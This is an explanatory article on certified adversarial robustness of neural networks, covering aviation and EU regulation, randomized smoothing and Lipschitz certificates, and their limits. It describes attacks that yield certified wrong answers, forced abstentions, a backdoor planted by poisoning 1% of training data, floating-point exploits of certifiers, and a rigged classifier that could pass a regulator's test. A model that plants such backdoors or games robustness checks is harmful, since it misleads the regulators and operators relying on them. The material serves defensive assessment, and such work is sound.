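A guidance concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists objectives for developers, who have to show that a model meets its requirements and behaves stably across all its operating conditions. Developers may choose their own methods, but Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone is not enough. They note that conventional software assurance has worked for some machine-learning systems up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. More critical systems need additional methods.

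In one of its objectives, EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. The agency acknowledges that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose to be useful for large networks. Its latest draft splits the objective into a bound set in advance and a check of the finished model. According to Christensen and colleagues, testing every entry in the collision-avoidance table satisfies the check, but the advance bound still cannot be achieved for large networks.

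The draft is still a proposal, which EASA (2026) presented to a conference of aviation regulators in September alongside proposed rules on trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these rules follow the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. The article does not explicitly require these measures to include a proof, so a developer could try to comply with attack-based testing and monitoring.

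ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving what a system will do. The standard does not require anyone to use them.

### Is a guarantee with a 0.1% chance of error good enough?

Randomized smoothing usually relies on sampling, so its certificates can be wrong. Hu et al.'s LipNeXt paper argues that even a false certificate rate below 0.1% makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses, where guarantees must be absolute. It adds that lowering the rate would require sampling significantly more noisy images.

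*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) instead proposes statistical certification for AI regulation. It argues that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons and requires full access to a model's weights. LipNeXt shows that the size limit does not apply to networks designed for certification. The objection about access is stronger, because a Lipschitz bound also requires the weights, while smoothing requires only the ability to run the model.

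Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the system. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety equipment, has four levels for protective functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is a 0.1% chance of failure each time the function is needed. For airliners, catastrophic failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single limit for all security-critical uses would not match how engineers treat other components.

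The user can also lower the 0.1%, and doing so takes less computation than Hu and colleagues suggest. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, reducing the permitted error probability α from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest radius the certifier can return from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Keeping it at 3.8σ takes three times as many copies, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

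The 0.1% is an upper limit on the probability that the sample overstates the top class's share of the vote. An overstatement makes the certificate false only if the model's true robust radius is smaller than the stated one, and the true radius is often larger than the proof requires. The share of false certificates can therefore be lower than one in a thousand.

Hu and colleagues' concern is more serious when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the system draws new noise for every attempt and α is 0.001, an attacker who submits an input 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. Lowering α to one in a billion reduces that chance to at most one in a million. The operator can also limit the number of attempts.

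Deterministic certificates do not eliminate error either. Rounding errors and bugs have caused verifiers to give wrong verdicts, and a certificate can apply to a prediction that was already wrong. LipNeXt misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which is 73 times the 0.1% limit on false certificates. An attacker cannot necessarily choose which images are misclassified, so the two kinds of error are not equally dangerous. Still, in a system with that error rate, reducing false certificates from 0.1% to zero would improve overall reliability only slightly.

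Rosenfeld's certificate for tampered labels shows that smoothing does not always need sampling. It still does for large image networks, where the computing time is a stronger objection than the 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for one ImageNet image, and using three times as many copies would take about five and a half minutes. That delay is acceptable for a lender but not for an aircraft that needs new advice every second. A Lipschitz network, by contrast, can produce its certificate in the same run as its answer.

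## When does a guarantee fail to protect?

A system can be open to attack even when its certificate is true. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to think it does. Mangal and colleagues (2023) proved that a model that answers only when it can certify an input never accepts an adversarial example. The two claims are compatible because they make different assumptions about how far an attacker can change the input.

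### Certificates for wrong answers

A certified answer can still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the answer is stable. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class a 75% share of the vote. The smoothing formula can certify its answer for every image at a radius of about 0.67σ, but with ten equally common classes, the classifier is right only 10% of the time.

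An attacker can also produce certified wrong answers on purpose. Most attacks stop just across the decision boundary, where certified radii are tiny. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which keeps going until nearly all the noisy copies of the altered image get the same wrong label. This takes a large change. To make it hard to notice, the attack penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in the average colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue, so the result looks like soft shading.

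On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.47 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attacked ones. A system that treated larger certificates as more trustworthy would have ranked the attacked images higher on average. The attack was less effective on ImageNet, where attacked images had an average radius of 0.64 with σ = 1.0, compared with 1.04 for unaltered ones.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) needed smaller changes in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. They altered only the regions that matter most to the classifier and followed the outlines of objects, which made the changes harder to see. Some of their misclassified ImageNet images had larger certified radii than the originals. Both groups stress that the certificates remain true, since the images around each altered image get the same wrong label.

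Certificates can also help an attacker. If the system reveals that an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker knows that no smaller change will work and can start searching beyond that distance. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack using this information found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The attack doesn't break the guarantee, but Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

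More broadly, they worry that users who hear "guaranteed" will drop other safeguards. In response to the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, they warn that it may create complacency and "security theatre". This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens. It is a reason to describe certificates accurately, but it doesn't count against using them alongside other protections.

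### Why both sides are right

The theorem of Mangal and colleagues covers the inference-time check from the first section. If a system accepts only inputs certified at radius ε, and an attacker moves an input by no more than ε, then the altered input, if accepted, gets the same answer as the original.

The limit on the attacker's change appears in the proof but not in the theorem's formal statement, which says that an accepted input "is not an adversarial example". Cullen and colleagues accept this conclusion for attackers who stay within the certified radius, but their examples involve attackers who go beyond it.

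An attacker has to move a picture well beyond its certified radius to obtain a certified wrong answer. Suppose the model certifies the original picture as "cat" at radius r₁ and the altered picture as "dog" at radius r₂. No input can get both answers, so the certified balls around the two pictures cannot overlap, and the pictures must be at least r₁ + r₂ apart. With the average radii from the Shadow Attack on CIFAR-10, that minimum distance is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. But a change of that size need not be visible, because changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by slightly more than five brightness steps out of 255 is enough to cover the distance.

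A certificate rules out every answer-changing attack up to the certified radius, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it provides no information about whether someone has attacked an input. How much protection it gives depends on the attacker's *budget*, the largest change the attacker can make.

Suppose an input has a true robust radius of 4 and the attacker's budget is 3. An exact certifier would let the system accept the input safely, but a loose one that can prove only a radius of 2 leaves the operator with two bad options. If the system requires a certified radius of 3, it rejects an input that no attack within the budget could have affected. If it requires only 2, it may also accept an input that an attacker moved by 2.5 from one class into another, because a certified radius below the attacker's budget cannot rule out an attack that uses the whole budget.

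### Comparing the radius with the attacker's budget

The certified radius and the attack budget have to use the same norm. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a budget of 8/255 per value corresponds to an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2.

Cohen and colleagues reported ImageNet results at ℓ2 radii from 0.5 to 3 in 2019. Even the largest of these is only a quarter of 12.2. More recent results are at similar or smaller radii:

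| ℓ2 radius | Largest covered change to every value, in brightness steps | Where the radius comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (36/255) | 0.09 | LipNeXt, 41.2% of ImageNet certified |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | LipNeXt, 22.4% certified |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | Smoothing with σ = 1.0 in Sun and colleagues' tests, 24.0% certified |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results |
| 12.2 | 8 | The radius needed for a budget of 8/255 |

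Adding more noise will not close this gap. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so a radius of 12.2 needs σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. Even at σ = 1.0, the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was only 44% accurate.

An ℓ2 certificate covers some of the changes available to an attacker who can alter every value, such as those confined to a few values, but the attacker has no reason to choose only those changes.

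An ℓ∞ certificate can also fail to cover changes that are small in ℓ2. At 8/255, it covers a change of 8 steps to every value but not a change of 9 steps to a single value, even though the ℓ2 size of that change is only 0.035. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for a certificate of radius r in norm p and an attacker limited in norm q. The certificate covers the attacker's changes up to size r when q < p, and up to r·d^(1/q − 1/p) when q > p, where d is the number of values in the input. The table's second column shows the case p = 2, q = ∞.

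Changes outside the certified ball need not succeed, but against those the operator has only observed robustness to rely on.

### Rotations, patches and wording

Some changes that people barely notice are large in every pixel norm. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves almost all of its edges. Mangal and colleagues point out that no ℓp ball represents the set of rotated images, but that researchers can limit the angle and certify against rotations within that limit. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

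A sticker completely changes a small area of an image. If it covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and changes each colour value by half the brightness range, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 28. Every radius in the table is far smaller. *CertMask* (2025) provides a separate certificate for such patches, using masks that cover parts of the image.

An attacker may be able to reverse a text classifier's prediction about a review by replacing a few words with synonyms. A certificate can cover a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted words, but an attacker who rewrites the whole sentence can easily exceed that number.

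Each certificate covers only the kind of change it was proved for. A classifier with one certificate for rotations and another for stickers has no guarantee for a rotated image with a sticker on it unless someone proves that case too.

Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a model against every change that leaves an input looking the same to people, because "looking the same" has no formal definition. A second model could judge whether two images look the same, but an attacker might fool both models at once. They still consider ℓp certificates worthwhile as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails on tiny pixel changes is unlikely to be safe against more sophisticated ones. Their argument also implies that a proof will always cover fewer changes than people would call harmless.

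### Forcing the system to abstain

When a system rejects uncertified inputs, attackers can try to stop it from answering instead of trying to change its answer. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every defence based on checking local robustness has this weakness, even if its certifier is complete.

Suppose the system requires a certified radius of 3, the attacker's budget is also 3, and an input lies 4 from the decision boundary. The attacker cannot change the answer, but can move the input to within 1 of the boundary, so the certifier correctly rejects it. The input would have to start at least 6 from the boundary to be safe from rejection.

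In general, a system with an exact certifier accepts every attacked version of an input only if the input's true radius is at least 2ε. A loose certifier raises this requirement. If it can prove only a fraction c of any true radius, the input needs a true radius of at least

ε(1 + 1/c)

With c = ½ this is 3ε, or 9 in the example. A looser guarantee therefore makes it easier for an attacker to force abstentions, but not to change an answer.

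Certified accuracy on unaltered images can overstate how many images a system will still accept under attack. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49.5% at a radius of 0.5 and 28.6% at 1.0. A change of size 0.5 can reduce a smoothing certificate by at most 0.5. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 will therefore still accept the 28.6% after such a change, apart from sampling errors. An attacker may be able to make it reject the 20.9% that were certified at 0.5 but not at 1.0.

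Attackers who can tamper with training can do more damage. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an attack that plants a hidden weakness, or *backdoor*, in the model. The backdoor is activated by a *trigger*, such as a small pattern in the image. The model passes its tests because the test images don't contain the trigger. When the attacker adds it to an input, the certifier can no longer prove that the model's answer is robust. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect.

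The rejected inputs then go to whatever fallback the system uses. Suppose staff normally handle 5% of inputs, and an attacker who supplies 10% of all inputs adds the trigger to each one. If the system rejects all of the attacker's inputs, staff have to handle 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% of inputs, nearly three times as many as before. If nobody is available to handle them, the attacker has shut down part of the service without causing any wrong certified answers.

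### Proofs that ignore rounding

Most certificates rest on proofs about exact real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format). A correct proof can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs.

#### Randomized smoothing

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exposes the problem with one line of code. It receives a number x and answers "yes" if

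(x − a) + a = x

where a is 210/255. In exact arithmetic this is always true. On a computer, it depends on which digits survive the rounding. If x is the result of adding noise to a, the test nearly always succeeds. If x is the result of adding noise to 0, it succeeds only 46% of the time, because numbers near zero can have finer digits that are lost in the calculation.

The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" at 210/255 and "no" at 0. These inputs are 0.82 apart, but with σ = 0.5, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. The certificate was wrong because of rounding, not unlucky sampling. The smoothing proof requires the noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap, but rounding leaves traces that let a classifier tell them apart.

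These traces add up across an image. Voráček and Hein applied the same test to every colour value of CIFAR-10 images and obtained a certified radius of 3.8 with σ = 1. Yet raising 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness step each, which moves the image by less than 0.09, changed the smoothed classifier's answer.

They also built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could pass a regulator's robustness test without having a robust system by using such a classifier near known test images and an ordinary network everywhere else.

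Voráček and Hein's repair rounds the noisy images to a fixed grid of brightness levels. It draws the noisy values directly from the exact probabilities of those levels, so it never adds floating-point noise to an image. The certifier can reuse the same noise for every image, so certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. On 500 test images, certified accuracy differed from the usual procedure's by at most 0.4 percentage points. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary networks, but the repair takes so little computation that there is little reason to leave it out.

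#### Lipschitz certificates

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether a loose certificate leaves enough room for rounding errors. The test used the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, which calculates with exact fractions, although the networks it certifies run in floating point.

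On three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search on test images found none at the radii people actually use, from 0.141 to 0.3. So in practice, the slack covered these networks' rounding errors.

The guarantee failed to protect when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.34 and 1,000,000.30 are both stored as 1,000,000.3125. Subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 in both cases, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.30 is lost.

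The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of them. In a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed other false certificates.

Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the program that runs has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and requires a larger margin:

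margin > Lε + E

Here L limits how fast the margin can change, and E limits the total effect of rounding on the margin, at x and anywhere within ε of it. Running the network at higher precision before deployment can provide measurements that make E smaller. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
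|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing images (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |

The repaired certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false, and it takes only milliseconds per input. The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the conservative bound on rounding. This bound grows with the size of the inputs relative to the radius, and CIFAR-10 has large inputs and a small radius. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.

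#### Other differences between proof and program

The order of additions can also matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed software varies in how it orders and combines such operations, so a proof for one machine may not hold on another. Murray's theory does not yet cover combined operations or specialized hardware.

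Rounding also affects the calculation of the radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* reports attacks that exploit rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, with success rates of up to 15% on a neural network. That figure is for changes whose size is measured with ordinary floating-point software. When the exact size has to be within the radius, the attacks still sometimes succeed, but less often. The paper proposes fixing this with rounded interval arithmetic, which stores each result as a range certain to contain the true value.

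Some guarantees fail because of simple programming errors. The original code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* certified an input at any radius if its class scores were all equal. Such an input has a margin of zero, so the correct radius is zero. According to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, an attacker who knows the weights can find these inputs with an ordinary gradient search.

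### Tests for a loose certificate

If a loose certificate passes the following tests, it causes unnecessary rejections and possibly lower accuracy, which engineers can weigh against the harm that attacks would do. If it fails any of them, the system may be unprotected or unusable under attack, even if the certified radius is very close to the true one.

1. **The perturbation set matches the attacker.** A certificate for small pixel changes is not enough if attackers can rotate the image, put a sticker on the object or rewrite the text.
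2. **The radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget in the same norm.** On a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 fails this test for an attacker who can change every value by even one brightness step.
3. **The system checks each input and acts on the result.** Certified accuracy on a test set bounds the error rate on similar inputs under attack, but it does not identify which answers to trust.
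4. **The model is accurate on the inputs it certifies.** Engineers have to measure this separately, because a certificate can protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.
5. **The fallback can handle forced rejections.** Engineers should estimate its workload from attacked inputs, since certified accuracy on unaltered ones can make the workload look too small.
6. **The proof covers the program that runs.** This includes its number format, its order of operations and the certifier's own code.
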